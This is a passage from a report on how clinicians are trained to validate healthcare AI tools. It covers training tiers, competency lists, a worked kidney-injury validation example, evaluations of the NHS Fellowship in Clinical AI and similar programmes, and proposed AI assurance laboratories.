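A hospital without a data science team still has clinicians, and much of a validation depends on them, from defining the tool's use to checking its labels. Few clinicians have trained for this. A review of curricula for 71 UK postgraduate medical specialties found few digital health skills of any kind, as Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) report in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*

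### Three levels of training

Misra and colleagues, who work in British hospitals and universities, want all clinicians to get a few hours of training in the basics, most to get product training and some to train as champions. Their article is a commentary, so they do not test whether such training works.

| Training | Who gets it | Who teaches it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | All clinicians | Clinical educators in many settings | Content varies between professions and regions |
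| Product training | Most clinicians | The vendor, with help from the hospital | The vendor overlooks risks particular to the hospital |
| Champion training | Some clinicians | A mixed team of AI experts who know the NHS | Vendors or central NHS bodies hire the champions away |

Basic training should teach clinicians why a tool's reasoning is often opaque and why its performance can drop in a new hospital or over time. It should also teach them that, contrary to common belief, current products do not keep learning from the patients they are used on. Clinicians should then be able to answer a patient's simple questions about AI.

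Product training teaches staff how to operate one tool, what its errors look like in daily work, and which patients it does not suit. Vendors of AI medical devices have to provide this training, but Misra and colleagues want hospitals to help design it because the same product can serve different purposes in different places.

A clinical champion has deep knowledge of one clinical field and enough technical and operational knowledge to lead AI work in it. Hospitals need a champion early because this work typically starts at least two years before a tool goes live. Misra and colleagues consider the supply of champions a rate-limiting step for AI in the NHS.

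Health Education England's *Defining the archetypes*, part of a 2022 report with the NHS AI Lab, groups people by what they do with AI, whatever their profession or seniority. Shapers set national policy and rules. Drivers lead AI work in a local health organisation and decide what to buy. Creators build AI tools, Embedders install and check them, and Users work with them. The same clinician can be a Creator, an Embedder and a User.

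The report illustrates these roles with a fictional tool that decides which chest X-rays radiologists should read first. When a second region buys it, the Drivers compare it with other products, negotiate the contract and find people to monitor it. The Embedders appraise the existing validation results, decide whether the region needs local validation, and run it if so. The Users override the tool when it is likely to be wrong, and report errors.

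Misra and colleagues link their champions to the Drivers, but in this example the Embedders read the validation results. A champion with only a Driver's skills could win a budget and assemble a team but not be able to tell whether the tool had passed its test, so champions also need some of an Embedder's training to take part in validation. Health Education England adds that some Embedder and Creator roles are still rare in healthcare and that employers will have to create the jobs.

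### What the competency lists ask for

Medical education bodies have mostly responded by listing competencies, the things a doctor should be able to do. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published a national list, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, in 2026. According to its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, the aim is for students and practising physicians to be able to use and evaluate AI alongside data scientists and health system leaders. In the study *What and when*, a panel worked towards agreement over several rounds and arrived at seven competencies and 37 learning objectives for medical students.

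These lists usually include evaluation, but often with little detail. *AI Competency* names it as one of five usual domains, along with AI fundamentals, ethics and law, data handling, and the use of tools. In *What the AI era doctor should know*, Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues (2026) collected proposals for medical students from 54 sources in 22 countries and merged them into 37 competencies with 170 learning objectives. Critical appraisal of AI output appeared in 35 of the sources, but only nine included anything on a model's performance, validation and errors, and only eight on implementation and quality assurance.

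Nearly half of the sources were editorials or opinion pieces, and only eight reported outcomes from a curriculum. The lists are therefore good evidence of what educators consider important, but they don't reliably show what a clinician needs in order to check a tool.

The 170 objectives would also take far longer to teach than Misra and colleagues' few hours of basics. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 42 hours. A medical school that adopts such a list has to decide which parts every student needs and which it can leave to future champions.

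### Reading a validation report

An invented example shows what clinicians could contribute after each kind of training. A hospital tests a tool that predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within 48 hours. The project team sends this summary to a clinical committee and concludes that the tool is highly accurate and ready for use.

| Measure | Result |
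|---|---|
| Patients tested | 2,000 |
| Patients who developed acute kidney injury | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.8% |
| AUROC | 0.91 |
| Alerts | 80, of which 28 were correct |
| Average predicted risk among patients with an alert | 70% |
| Cases caught in patients without chronic kidney disease | 24 of 30 |
| Cases caught in patients with chronic kidney disease | 4 of 10 |

A clinician who has learned only the basics should notice that only 35% of the alerts were right, even though the tool's accuracy was 96.8%. The tool also missed 12 of the 40 patients who became ill, so a patient without an alert may still be in danger. These two facts are enough to challenge the team's conclusion in a meeting, even if the clinician can't say what the team should do next.

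Someone with product training should work out what the results mean for patient care. Patients with an alert had an average predicted risk of 70%, but only 35% developed kidney injury, so staff should not take the displayed percentage literally. The tool also caught fewer than half the cases among patients with chronic kidney disease. Staff should keep testing those patients' blood as often as they would without the tool, and report every injury it misses.

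A champion should see that the accuracy figure is useless. Only 2% of the patients developed kidney injury, so a tool that never gave an alert would have been right 98% of the time. The champion should also see that 40 cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The measured sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. For patients with chronic kidney disease, the range is 17% to 69%.

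If the tool worked equally well in both groups, a gap as large as this one would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the team had compared ten separate sets of patients, it would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of finding at least one such gap by chance, so the champion should ask how many groups the team examined. To estimate sensitivity in chronic kidney disease to within 10 points, the hospital would need about 92 cases, nine times as many as it has.

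A champion who is a kidney specialist would also question the labels. A common definition of acute kidney injury includes any rise in blood creatinine, a waste product, of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. In people with chronic kidney disease, creatinine is already high and can fluctuate by that much without a new injury, so some of the six "missed" cases may not have been acute kidney injury. A specialist could read those six charts in an afternoon and should do so before anyone retrains the model.

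The champion can leave the calibration to a statistician, who can rescale the predicted risks, although with only 40 cases the correction would itself be uncertain. The sensible recommendation is to run a silent trial and collect more cases.

### Checklists and audits

Reporting standards help readers notice what a report leaves out. The main standard for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024. Researchers who follow it state where their patients came from, how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. The kidney summary gives no dates, no definition of kidney injury and no account of missing data, so a reader using the checklist would send it back. But the checklist covers only whether a report is complete, so a team can satisfy every item while describing a bad tool.

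The medical algorithmic audit, published in 2022, is a procedure for finding the ways a tool fails and the harm each failure could do. The auditors define the tool's intended use, map how it fits into care, list possible failures and gather the documents and data. They then test the tool by reviewing its errors for patterns, comparing its results across groups of patients and feeding it altered inputs. Finally, they decide how to reduce the risks they found.

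Misra and colleagues suggest using such audits to decide what product training should cover, and cite an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The system was very accurate overall, but the auditors found more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. A trainer can turn that finding into a rule that users should not rely on the system when a patient has Paget's disease. The audit needs clinicians because a radiologist is far more likely than a data scientist to recognise that several of the images the system got wrong show the same bone disease.

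### What classroom courses achieve

Educators often grade evidence about training on Kirkpatrick's four-step scale: learners' satisfaction; their knowledge, skills and confidence; their behaviour at work; and the effects on the organisation or its patients. Tolentino, Baradaran and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Frameworks and Educational Programs in AI for Medical Students*, searched the literature up to May 2023 and found 30 AI programmes for medical students, residents and practising physicians, of which only six had a published evaluation.

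| Strongest outcome measured | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2 |
| Attitudes or self-rated understanding | 2 |
| Answers to questions or results on a task | 2 |
| Behaviour at work | 0 |
| Effects on the organisation or patients | 0 |

Only two programmes used a more objective measure. A course asked the same questions before and after its lectures and found that scores improved, and a workshop reported improvement on successive sets of data. Few programmes prepared people for validation. All 19 papers describing the programmes mentioned applications of AI, but only seven mentioned critical appraisal of it.

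*A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs* (van Kooten, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a course in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 11 senior radiology residents and one radiologist. Over three eight-hour days, they learned how algorithms learn, how to measure their performance, and how they are used in research and practice. Participants' average confidence in understanding AI rose from 3.25 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale. However, they gave both ratings after the course, when they knew it was supposed to have helped them, and the evaluation did not test their knowledge.

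The result was weaker on the question closest to validation. Only five of the 12 agreed that the course had made them more confident about evaluating new AI projects, and the other seven were indifferent. Participants also wanted to hear more from radiologists who had already chosen and introduced AI software.

Some later studies use better measures. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-PACE* that a four-week AI course raised pre-medical students' knowledge scores, but note that it ran at one site and had no long-term follow-up. But self-ratings remain the usual measure. In *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues (2026) found 12 studies of how health workers understand AI, and most of those that measured understanding used self-rating questionnaires.

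One exception tested general practice trainees in China, who read simulated answers from GPT-4o to examination-style clinical questions and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Marking answers this way is much closer to checking a note-writing tool. The trainees struggled to identify the errors.

Participants evidently like short courses and feel more capable after them, and a few courses have improved test scores, but none of this shows that graduates can take part in a validation. Higher confidence without more skill could do harm if it makes a committee member more willing to approve something like the kidney tool. A course could measure the relevant skill cheaply by giving learners a flawed validation report before and after teaching and counting the flaws they find. In fellowships with hospital projects, supervisors can go further and observe what people do with real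 data.

### Whether clinicians should learn to code

The case for teaching clinicians to build a model is that they see for themselves how it can go wrong. A resident who has trained a model that performs very well on past patients but fails on new ones will probably remember to ask which patients a vendor used. In one of the courses that Tolentino and colleagues reviewed, participants felt they understood Python code better afterwards and felt more confident about analysing a research paper. But the course taught several subjects together, so the coding may not be what raised their confidence.

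Only two of the 12 participants in the Groningen course for residents found the sessions on building an algorithm useful. They rated the lectures on fundamentals and the discussions with experts most useful. Before the course, one resident had advised against analysing the architecture of neural networks in detail and asked for the vocabulary needed to read and criticise AI papers. The algorithm-building sessions used material from Orange, a data-analysis program that doesn't require writing code, so the ratings count against model-building exercises in general more than against programming. The ratings may not reflect how much participants learned, because learners can be poor judges of what teaches them most.

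Researchers disagree about how much theory a doctor needs. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that some wanted physicians to learn core computer science, while others thought physicians need not understand every part of a model if somebody can validate its results. The second position makes sense only if the validation is good, so skill in reading validations becomes more important. McGrath and colleagues want doctors to be able to interpret sensitivity and AUROC without necessarily calculating them.

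The kidney report required arithmetic, an understanding of chance and knowledge of kidney disease, but no programming. Clinicians who will build models or extract data themselves should learn to program, and some champions may find it useful for working with data scientists. For everyone else, the time would be better spent on practice with real validation results.

### Training everyone or a few

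Misra and colleagues expect that within a few years all clinicians will meet patients whose care has involved AI, even if they never use a tool themselves. Any of them may have to interpret a record or answer a patient's question. McGrath and colleagues worry that untrained physicians will become passive consumers of AI output. Hunt and colleagues collected 54 sources, of which 27 recommended mandatory teaching, 13 recommended electives and 14 did not specify.

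The objection to teaching every clinician the basics is that a few hours will not prepare anyone to check a tool. In a hospital with 3,000 clinicians, three hours of teaching each would take 9,000 hours, about what five people work in a year. The same hours could release 25 clinicians for one day a week for a year. A hospital that urgently needs to validate its tools would get more from those 25, provided somebody could train them.

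But champions can't investigate errors that nobody reports. They depend on ward staff, who see when a tool fails. A hospital could start by training champions and the users of its riskiest tools, then teach the basics to other staff over time. That order would fit the two years of preparation that champions need. Having 25 champions would also limit the damage if a vendor hired one away.

### Room in the curriculum and people to teach

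Medical curricula are already close to full, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum* (Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues, 2026) describes educators' difficulty in adding AI without displacing essential clinical skills. Learning to read a calibration plot should not come at the expense of learning to examine a patient, a skill doctors also need to judge alerts well.

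McGrath and colleagues propose teaching AI within existing subjects such as biostatistics and evidence-based medicine, and returning to it throughout a doctor's career. They argue that people may forget what they learn in a short, isolated course, though the Groningen study did not follow participants for long enough to show this. Their approach would suit validation well because students already learn sensitivity and positive predictive value for blood tests and scans, and a teacher could use an AI alert as the example with little extra teaching time. Calibration, drift and label leakage would still need to be taught separately.

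Two educators and an AI expert called for a larger change at the AAMC's annual meeting in November 2026, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026). They urged schools to quickly change what they teach and to focus on physicians' human skills. Following that advice could free time by removing older material, but technical teaching about AI would have to compete with communication and bedside skills for those hours.

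Even with room in the timetable, schools need people to teach AI. The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to the AAMC. Morales-Cevallos and colleagues report that many educators lack the training to lead this teaching. McGrath and colleagues find that younger lecturers are often keen on AI but may avoid teaching it to students who could know more than they do. Pylman (2025) has drawn up separate AI competencies for medical teachers. In *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, the AAMC recommends that schools involve computer scientists and ethicists.

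The Groningen course shows the staff and time such collaboration takes. Its team included AI engineers from another university, data scientists, radiologists with AI experience, two programme directors and a resident. They spent about two hours a week for 20 months, or roughly 170 hours, on a three-day course for 12 people. Later courses should take less time because the material exists, but a hospital without a university partner would struggle to assemble that team. The engineers, data scientists and experienced clinicians who can teach validation are also the people hospitals need to carry it out, so in the short term teaching leaves them less time to check tools.

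## Which programmes train clinicians to develop and validate algorithms, and do they work?

A fellowship can ease the conflict between teaching validation and doing it, because the trainee joins a team that is already checking tools and does some of the work. The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI places doctors, nurses and other clinicians in an NHS hospital's AI team for two days a week for a year. It took 11 fellows in 2022 and about 30 in 2024. Health Innovation Network's *Fellowship in Clinical AI* (2023), an evaluation of the first year by an NHS innovation body in south London, found that fellows valued the experience and nearly all meant to keep working with AI. The evaluation did not test whether they had become better at judging algorithms or whether patients benefited.

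### A year in a hospital AI team

In a profile by King's Health Partners (2026), the fellowship's director describes joining the scientific computing team at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, while still a resident doctor. The director and a supervisor turned that placement into a pilot of the fellowship, which combined supervised project work with a curriculum for clinicians.

Fellows stay in their clinical jobs or training posts for the rest of the week. Their employer keeps paying them and reclaims two-fifths of the salary from whoever funds the place, according to the NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI's *Supervisor Onboarding Webinar*. Each fellow therefore gets about 100 days of protected time, before leave is deducted, compared with three days on the Groningen course for radiology residents. The programme's *Fellowship Role Description* requires good communication, advanced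 use of office software and the ability to pick up technical skills quickly. It lists programming, statistics and clinical trials as desirable rather than essential.

A new fellow shadows members of the AI team and then works on a project under an expert in clinical AI. Deng and colleagues, who wrote the curriculum, expect at least an hour of senior supervision a week and formal reviews at the start, middle and end of the year. Fellows also attend workshops about once a month, watch lectures from King's College London and do programming exercises online. The curriculum has five themes.

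| Theme | Examples of what fellows should learn |
|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | Preparing data, training a model, measuring its accuracy |
| Regulation and standards | Medical device rules, data protection, NHS clinical risk standards |
| Validation and evaluation | Appraising studies, local validation, monitoring, measuring bias |
| Integration and systems impact | Connecting a tool to hospital IT, redesigning routines, measuring effects on cost and patients |
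| Strategy and culture | Building a team, winning leaders' support, involving patients |

Under validation and evaluation, fellows should be able to appraise published research on an algorithm and understand how local validation works, including studies on new patients. They should also be able to set up monitoring for a live tool, with a process for detecting and handling harm, and to measure and reduce error and bias, for example with a medical algorithmic audit.

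Under these objectives, fellows must understand local validation but need not be able to run one. The example accuracy measures include recall and precision (the machine-learning names for sensitivity and positive predictive value) but not calibration, and the objectives do not mention sample size. A fellow might meet all of them and still not notice that 40 cases were too few to judge the kidney tool in the previous section.

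The workshops alone cannot fill these gaps. The draft calendar for the third cohort had a three-day introductory course and four themed days, only one of which was about validation and evaluation. What fellows learn about validation therefore depends mainly on their project.

### What fellows work on

A project at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London covered much of what a tool should go through before use. The hospital had an AI system that diagnoses diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina, from eye scans. Deng and colleagues describe a central role for the fellow in the validation needed for regulatory clearance. That validation would include tests on data from past patients, a silent trial and a medical algorithmic audit.

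At East Kent, a fellow in the first cohort worked on qXR, software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, for use in the emergency department. According to Health Innovation Network, the fellow audited 50 X-rays and used language-processing software to search many radiologists' reports. The fellow found missed abnormalities and late diagnoses, which strengthened the case for qXR.

Fifty X-rays are enough to show that doctors miss abnormalities, but too few to measure how well software finds them. Even if all 50 had been abnormal, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have had a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points. The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI's *Fellows' Publications* includes a later and fuller test, an external validation of a chest X-ray algorithm at the same trust. It also includes a guide for clinicians on deploying AI in the NHS.

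Much of the East Kent fellow's work involved introducing the software to the trust and had little to do with its accuracy. The fellow surveyed staff about the software, trained two departments to use it, and wrote the data protection assessment and operating procedures. The fellow also worked with the trust's procurement, legal, IT and clinical safety teams to bring it into use.

Another fellow helped introduce qER, software that flags bleeds, strokes and fractures on head CT scans, to emergency departments in England and Scotland. The fellow contributed to the trial protocol and listed the data that the supplier and the hospitals would collect.

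Neither project evaluated the live tool within the year. Contract delays held up the CT project, while the East Kent fellow struggled with slow IT integration and slow replies from the supplier. One fellow stayed on for 12 months and the other for six. Without those extensions, they would have finished just as the tools went live and missed the evaluation.

The same problem appeared in a later cohort. Heath (2025), a pathology trainee in north Wales, was working on an algorithm that screens tissue slides for signs of cancer. Halfway through the year, most of the work had gone into the business case and the legal framework, and data collection had not begun.

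Project titles suggest that few fellows build models. The supervisors' webinar lists 27 placements for the third cohort. Of their titles, 17 mention deployment, implementation or integration, and 13 mention evaluation, assessment, validation or monitoring, with six in both groups. At most two suggest that the fellow would help to develop an algorithm. This focus on deployment and evaluation suits hospitals that buy most of their AI, but the titles don't show who does the analysis. A fellow on an "evaluation" project may design the test or spend the year arranging access to data.

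### From a London pilot to a national programme

The first 11 fellows were all trainee doctors, working at five trusts in London and one in East Kent. The second cohort, which started in July 2023, was also open to dental trainees and to more regions, according to Health Education England's *Applications open for Fellowships in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*. Nurses, midwives, pharmacists and allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists, could apply from the third cohort, and optometrists from the fourth.

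Fletcher (2024), in *Scaling up a Clinical AI Fellowship*, reports that the programme grew over three cohorts from 11 fellows in two regions to 30 fellows in ten regions. London's share fell from ten of the 11 places in the first cohort to eight of the 27 placements listed for the third.

Fletcher adds that the central staff amounted to 1.5 FTE. That figure excludes the supervisors, who do much of the teaching. If 30 fellows each get an hour of supervision a week for 48 weeks, hospitals must provide 1,440 hours of expert time a year, close to a full-time post. In return, the fellows provide 12 FTE of clinicians' time, though they spend part of it on courses.

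The fifth cohort of the NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI runs from August 2026 to August 2027 (HISES, *Recruitment for Cohort 5 of the NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*). Recruitment for the sixth cohort, which starts in August 2027, was due to open in autumn 2026, according to Public Services Delivery Scotland.

Whether a clinician can apply depends on region as well as profession, because regional funding bodies choose to pay for different groups. Scotland funded three places in the fourth cohort, one for an allied health professional, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *Recruitment is now under way for cohort four*. But the two Scottish graduates whom Public Services Delivery Scotland congratulated in 2026 were doctors. Scotland offered four places in the fifth cohort, again with one for an allied health professional, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Fellowship in Clinical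 AI* (2025).

Other sponsors have added places. The British Society for Haematology (2024) advertised joint fellowships with the programme, and T-Pro, a company that sells clinical documentation software, agreed to fund two places in the fifth cohort. Ben Jeeves, T-Pro's chief clinical information officer, said the company wanted to help clinicians whose region did not fund them (Digital Health News' *Clinical AI fellowships to bring clinicians and industry together*).

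Guy's and St Thomas' also sells a version to overseas clinicians and their sponsors, the *Dual International Clinical AI Fellowship*, which cost £80,000 for 2025–26. The fee covers a full-time year that combines the AI fellowship with a clinical placement, so the cost of the AI training alone can't be worked out from it.

### What the evaluation found

Health Education England commissioned the evaluation while the first cohort was under way. The aims included improving the programme and determining its impact to justify funding beyond the second cohort. The funding aim gave the evaluators a reason to look for benefits, although they also reported many complaints. Their evidence comes mostly from conversations.

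| Method | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Five focus groups, held at the start, after five months and after 12 | All 11 fellows |
| Individual interviews | 3 fellows and 7 of the 9 supervisors |
| Further focus groups | 4 programme staff and 4 senior staff at Health Education England |
| Online feedback form | 11 of 36 people on the project teams |

All the fellows said they would do the fellowship again and recommend it. They felt more confident working with engineers and talking to sceptical colleagues, and most thought the placement had taught them things they could not have learned elsewhere. They also valued the workshops, mainly for access to experts and one another.

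The fellows' technical gains varied with their projects. Some learned to program well, a few from scratch. Others learned how the NHS buys and approves software, or how to run a trial of an AI tool. One said they had mainly learned how to evaluate algorithms in a clinical setting. The programme's staff acknowledged that some fellows had seen no deployment or monitoring.

At the end of the year, ten of the 11 fellows planned to work on an AI or digital project, some by extending their existing one. Four were joining another digital or AI fellowship, and three were starting or continuing a PhD in clinical AI. Only one planned to return to full-time clinical practice. However, the fellows had won their places in open competition, and some already had substantial technical experience, so many might have continued in digital or AI work anyway.

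### Whether host hospitals benefited

Supervisors and project staff disagreed about who gained from the placements. Some thought the fellow was the main or only beneficiary. One called the arrangement burdensome because the fellow needed "a lot of handholding". Another said the fellow had contributed a great deal and needed very little training. Most supervisors could not spare the planned hour a week, and some passed part of the teaching to colleagues.

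Responses to the online form were more favourable. Of the ten people who rated hosting a fellow, eight described it as positive and two as neutral. But six of the 11 replies came from supervisors, 25 people did not respond, and two of the six trusts sent no reply. The interviews are better evidence because they show when a fellow is useful.

One supervisor expected fellows to be most valuable in teams run by engineers, who lack a clinician's view. One such team, at King's College London, was developing software to extract information from medical reports and combine it with brain images, and the fellow was its only clinician. At first the fellow only judged whether the models' output made medical sense, a check that technical staff cannot do alone, but took on more technical work as the year went on.

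Another fellow complained of being used to label data for an existing algorithm, and left for a different project. But other fellows who had labelled or audited hundreds of images thought it had taught them how such tools work. Labelling is probably worth a fellow's time if the team then shows how the labels change the model, but a year of little else would be poor training.

Hosting a fellow may also do little for a trust's long-term capacity if the fellow works elsewhere. Some fellows worked clinically at one trust and did their AI project at another. One supervisor said this had made the project much harder, and the fellow could take their knowledge with them when the year ended. The fellow's own employer may benefit more, provided it gives them time afterwards to use what they learned.

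### Why good projects were hard to find

Few NHS teams had enough AI work to give a fellow a varied year. One supervisor thought two London trusts could probably offer one, but that the choice became "very thin on the ground" elsewhere. The programme had one project for each fellow, and 80% of the projects were in radiology, perhaps partly because the programme's staff belonged to a medical imaging centre at the time.

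Many fellows therefore worked outside their own specialty. Some did not mind, because they expected to use what they learned in any field. Others found that it slowed them down and hurt their careers. One fellow said senior colleagues doubted their commitment to the specialty. Another scored lower than usual at an annual training review, and thought that a project in their own field would have counted as research.

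Clinicians also contribute less to a validation outside their own specialty. A kidney specialist can question the labels used to test a kidney tool, but a fellow from another specialty has to learn about the disease first. The fellow would still learn how to organise a test, a skill they could use in other specialties.

Relying on a single project was risky too. When one project stalled, the fellow had little else to do and ended up with "a whole bunch of documents". Some fellows had no team. One wrote the code alone, using internet searches, and got an expert mentor only in the last two or three months.

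Most fellows found it workable to combine two days a week on their projects with their clinical jobs, but several regularly worked longer on the projects, and one felt they were not doing either job well. Some fellows lost time at the start because of delays with honorary contracts, which let a clinician work at a trust that does not employ them. One supervisor had to chase the paperwork personally and would not take part again on those terms.

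### What the programme changed

The programme's staff responded to many of these complaints during the evaluation. They asked host teams to identify risks in advance and, where possible, to offer work on more than one project. They also began briefing supervisors before placements and matching fellows to projects by preference. In the second cohort, almost all fellows got their first or second choice.

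The teaching changed as well. A first-cohort fellow said that the January workshop on evaluating algorithms covered what they had spent months trying to find out. The programme added an introductory course and taught basic topics earlier. By the third cohort, the evaluation workshop was in October, the third month of the programme.

University Hospitals Bristol offered the third cohort a placement that addresses the problem of slow projects by combining three tools at different stages. Fellows validate a locally built tool for intensive care, help introduce a product that prioritises waiting lists, and monitor an imaging device already in use. If one tool were delayed, a fellow could still work on the other two, and could learn about monitoring without waiting for a new product to go live. But each tool would get less attention, because fellows have two days a week for all three.

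The third cohort's rules also allow a project to change direction during the year and let the programme move a fellow to another host if a placement fails. Health Innovation Network studied only the first cohort, so its findings cannot show how much these changes helped.

### Does the fellowship produce better evaluators?

On Kirkpatrick's four-level scale, the evaluation provides good evidence that fellows were satisfied. Its evidence that they learned is weaker because they rated their own progress, with one reporting that their understanding of AI and healthcare technology had risen by 3,000% in six months.

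The fellows' finished work is stronger evidence. They helped put software into use, and one published a validation study. Few of the classroom courses in the previous section have similar evidence. But a validation study is a team's work, so the paper cannot show what its clinician author could do in a hospital without that team.

The evaluation did not measure results for patients. According to the evaluation, longer-term effects on the health system were outside its remit and would have been impossible to assess in the time. Fletcher nevertheless writes that the review affirmed the programme's "status as a high-impact initiative", which goes further than the evidence. The evaluation also did not test the director's hope that graduates will build AI teams around themselves, because it stopped when the first cohort finished.

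Later graduates' accounts show that the content still varies widely. In NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*, one 2025 graduate describes working on quality assurance and monitoring AI tools after they reach the market. Another explored environmental sustainability and how to fit AI into clinical care. Both were enthusiastic, but the first had much more practice relevant to monitoring a sepsis alert.

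The fellowship's certificate does not distinguish between these two kinds of experience, so an employer who wants someone to run a validation should ask a graduate for the protocol or analysis they worked on. The programme's staff considered outside accreditation for each fellow but worried that projects differed too much to guarantee a common standard, and that an accrediting body might take control of the curriculum. Health Innovation Network suggests, as a possible compromise, that the staff accredit the fellowship themselves and keep control of the curriculum.

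The test with a flawed validation report, described in the previous section, would work here too. One cohort finishes in the summer just before the next begins, so the programme could give both the same report and compare their results. Both cohorts would have gone through similar selection, so a large difference would be reasonable evidence that the graduates had learned something during the year. Finding out whether patients benefit would take much longer, because the programme would have to follow the tools that graduates approve or reject.

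### Programmes in which clinicians build AI

AIM-AHEAD CLINAQ, a US fellowship, puts more weight on developing algorithms. AIM-AHEAD is a research consortium on AI and health equity funded by the National Institutes of Health. CLINAQ fellows train for a year while continuing to practise, with a stipend of up to $55,475. The curriculum has four levels, and each fellow must build an AI solution as a project.

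Most hospitals need staff to test products whose inner workings the vendor may not disclose, which is a different job from building a model. Fellows who test only their own models have a stake in the result and may get little practice at challenging someone else's. CLINAQ would prepare fellows better for local validation if they also had to test one another's models on new patients.

Many of the first NHS fellows expected to learn to write algorithms, and some supervisors expected them to know how already. Several fellows later decided that learning this would have been a poor use of the year, although they still wanted to understand the basics. Those whose projects required programming found the online exercises very useful, but others found them less useful because they never applied what they learned. One fellow learned more from three days alongside experienced programmers at a hackathon,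 a short event where teams build something together, than from a year of the exercises.

A representative of Health Education England worried that the NHS might spend half a million pounds training a doctor and then turn that doctor into a software developer. The concern is reasonable for a health service short of clinicians. But having a few clinicians who can program may be worth the lost clinical time if they can extract data and check analyses themselves, especially in a hospital that cannot hire a data scientist.

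Wiggins and colleagues (2020) designed a data science pathway for senior radiology residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. Deng and colleagues adapted its content and structure for the NHS curriculum and borrowed its planning form, on which fellows list their strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The NHS programme has since expanded well beyond radiology to nurses, pharmacists and others who may never have worked with imaging software.

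### Company fellowships, certificates and general digital training

Technology companies, including T-Pro and Doximity, a US online network for doctors, also offer fellowships. T-Pro's programme is part-time, lasts 12 months and is separate from the NHS places it sponsors. Its fellows lead projects on clinical documentation and learn about governance and digital health. Jeeves said that working "on the other side of the fence" would reduce suspicion between clinicians and industry.

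A clinician can learn a lot from working inside a company, including how vendors test products and what they leave out of sales presentations. But the company chooses the projects and has a commercial interest in the results, so the experience does not replace independent validation in a hospital. One reader of the Digital Health News article asked whether the places were fully funded or simply gave a software supplier free clinical input. Applicants should find out which before they sign up. The NHS places that T-Pro sponsors carry less of this risk, because those fellows work on NHS projects under a clinical AI supervisor.

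Certificates and executive courses can teach the vocabulary of AI and how to read a study, but they give no practice with missing data, late contracts or disputed labels unless they include a supervised hospital project. Whatever their title, courses without such a project belong with the classroom courses in the previous section.

The Topol Digital Fellowship is larger than the Clinical AI fellowship but has a broader purpose. It takes around 50 people a year and supports digital change across the NHS, according to NHS Digital Academy's *Reflections on Cohort 5 of the Topol Digital Fellowship*. Some of its fellows may work on AI, but its places should not be counted as training in validation. Two fellows from the first Clinical AI cohort later joined the Topol programme, so adding the two programmes' places together would also count some people twice.

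In the table below, dashes mark missing information.

| | NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI | AIM-AHEAD CLINAQ | T-Pro's own fellowship | Topol Digital Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| Protected time | 2 days a week | Alongside practice; hours – | Part-time; hours – | – |
| Places a year | 11 in 2022, about 30 in 2024 | – | – | About 50 |
| Cost | Two-fifths of the fellow's salary, plus teaching and supervision | Stipend of up to $55,475 per fellow, plus teaching | – | – |
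| Building or validating | Mostly deploying and evaluating, some building | Building | Documentation projects | Digital change in general |
| Evidence of effect | Fellows' and supervisors' accounts from the first cohort; published projects | – | – | – |

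## Can shared services or software replace local experts?

The NHS fellowship trains about 30 clinicians a year, so most hospitals without anyone to evaluate AI will not get a graduate soon. They could instead share evaluators with other hospitals, or use software that does part of the work. Sharing saves a lot of labour when many hospitals use the same tool. But in the arrangements tried so far, a hospital still has to prepare its data, decide which errors matter and act on the result, unless its parent system has its own evaluation team.

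### Assurance laboratories

An assurance laboratory is an outside body that tests health AI for developers or hospitals. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a national network of them in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, arguing that the United States had guidance on how to evaluate AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the alternatives they considered, including local, government and commercial labs. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* objects that small hospitals could not afford their own labs and that labs run by large AI developers would be ethically doubtful.

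A central lab would be good at finding faults that a tool has at every hospital. One lab could have found the label leakage in Epic's first sepsis model before hundreds of hospitals started using it, but it could not have told each hospital how many alerts its wards would get.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, tried to build the network. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 labs in 2024, with report cards in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He told Axios that the labs would have no commercial ties to the vendors whose models they tested. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped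 AI labs*, attendees were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results.

The first service to open, in 2025, resembled one of the planned labs. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes how the company BeeKeeperAI runs vendors' heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Vendors pay according to the data, the time and the complexity of the model. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, thought a simple test could take a week.

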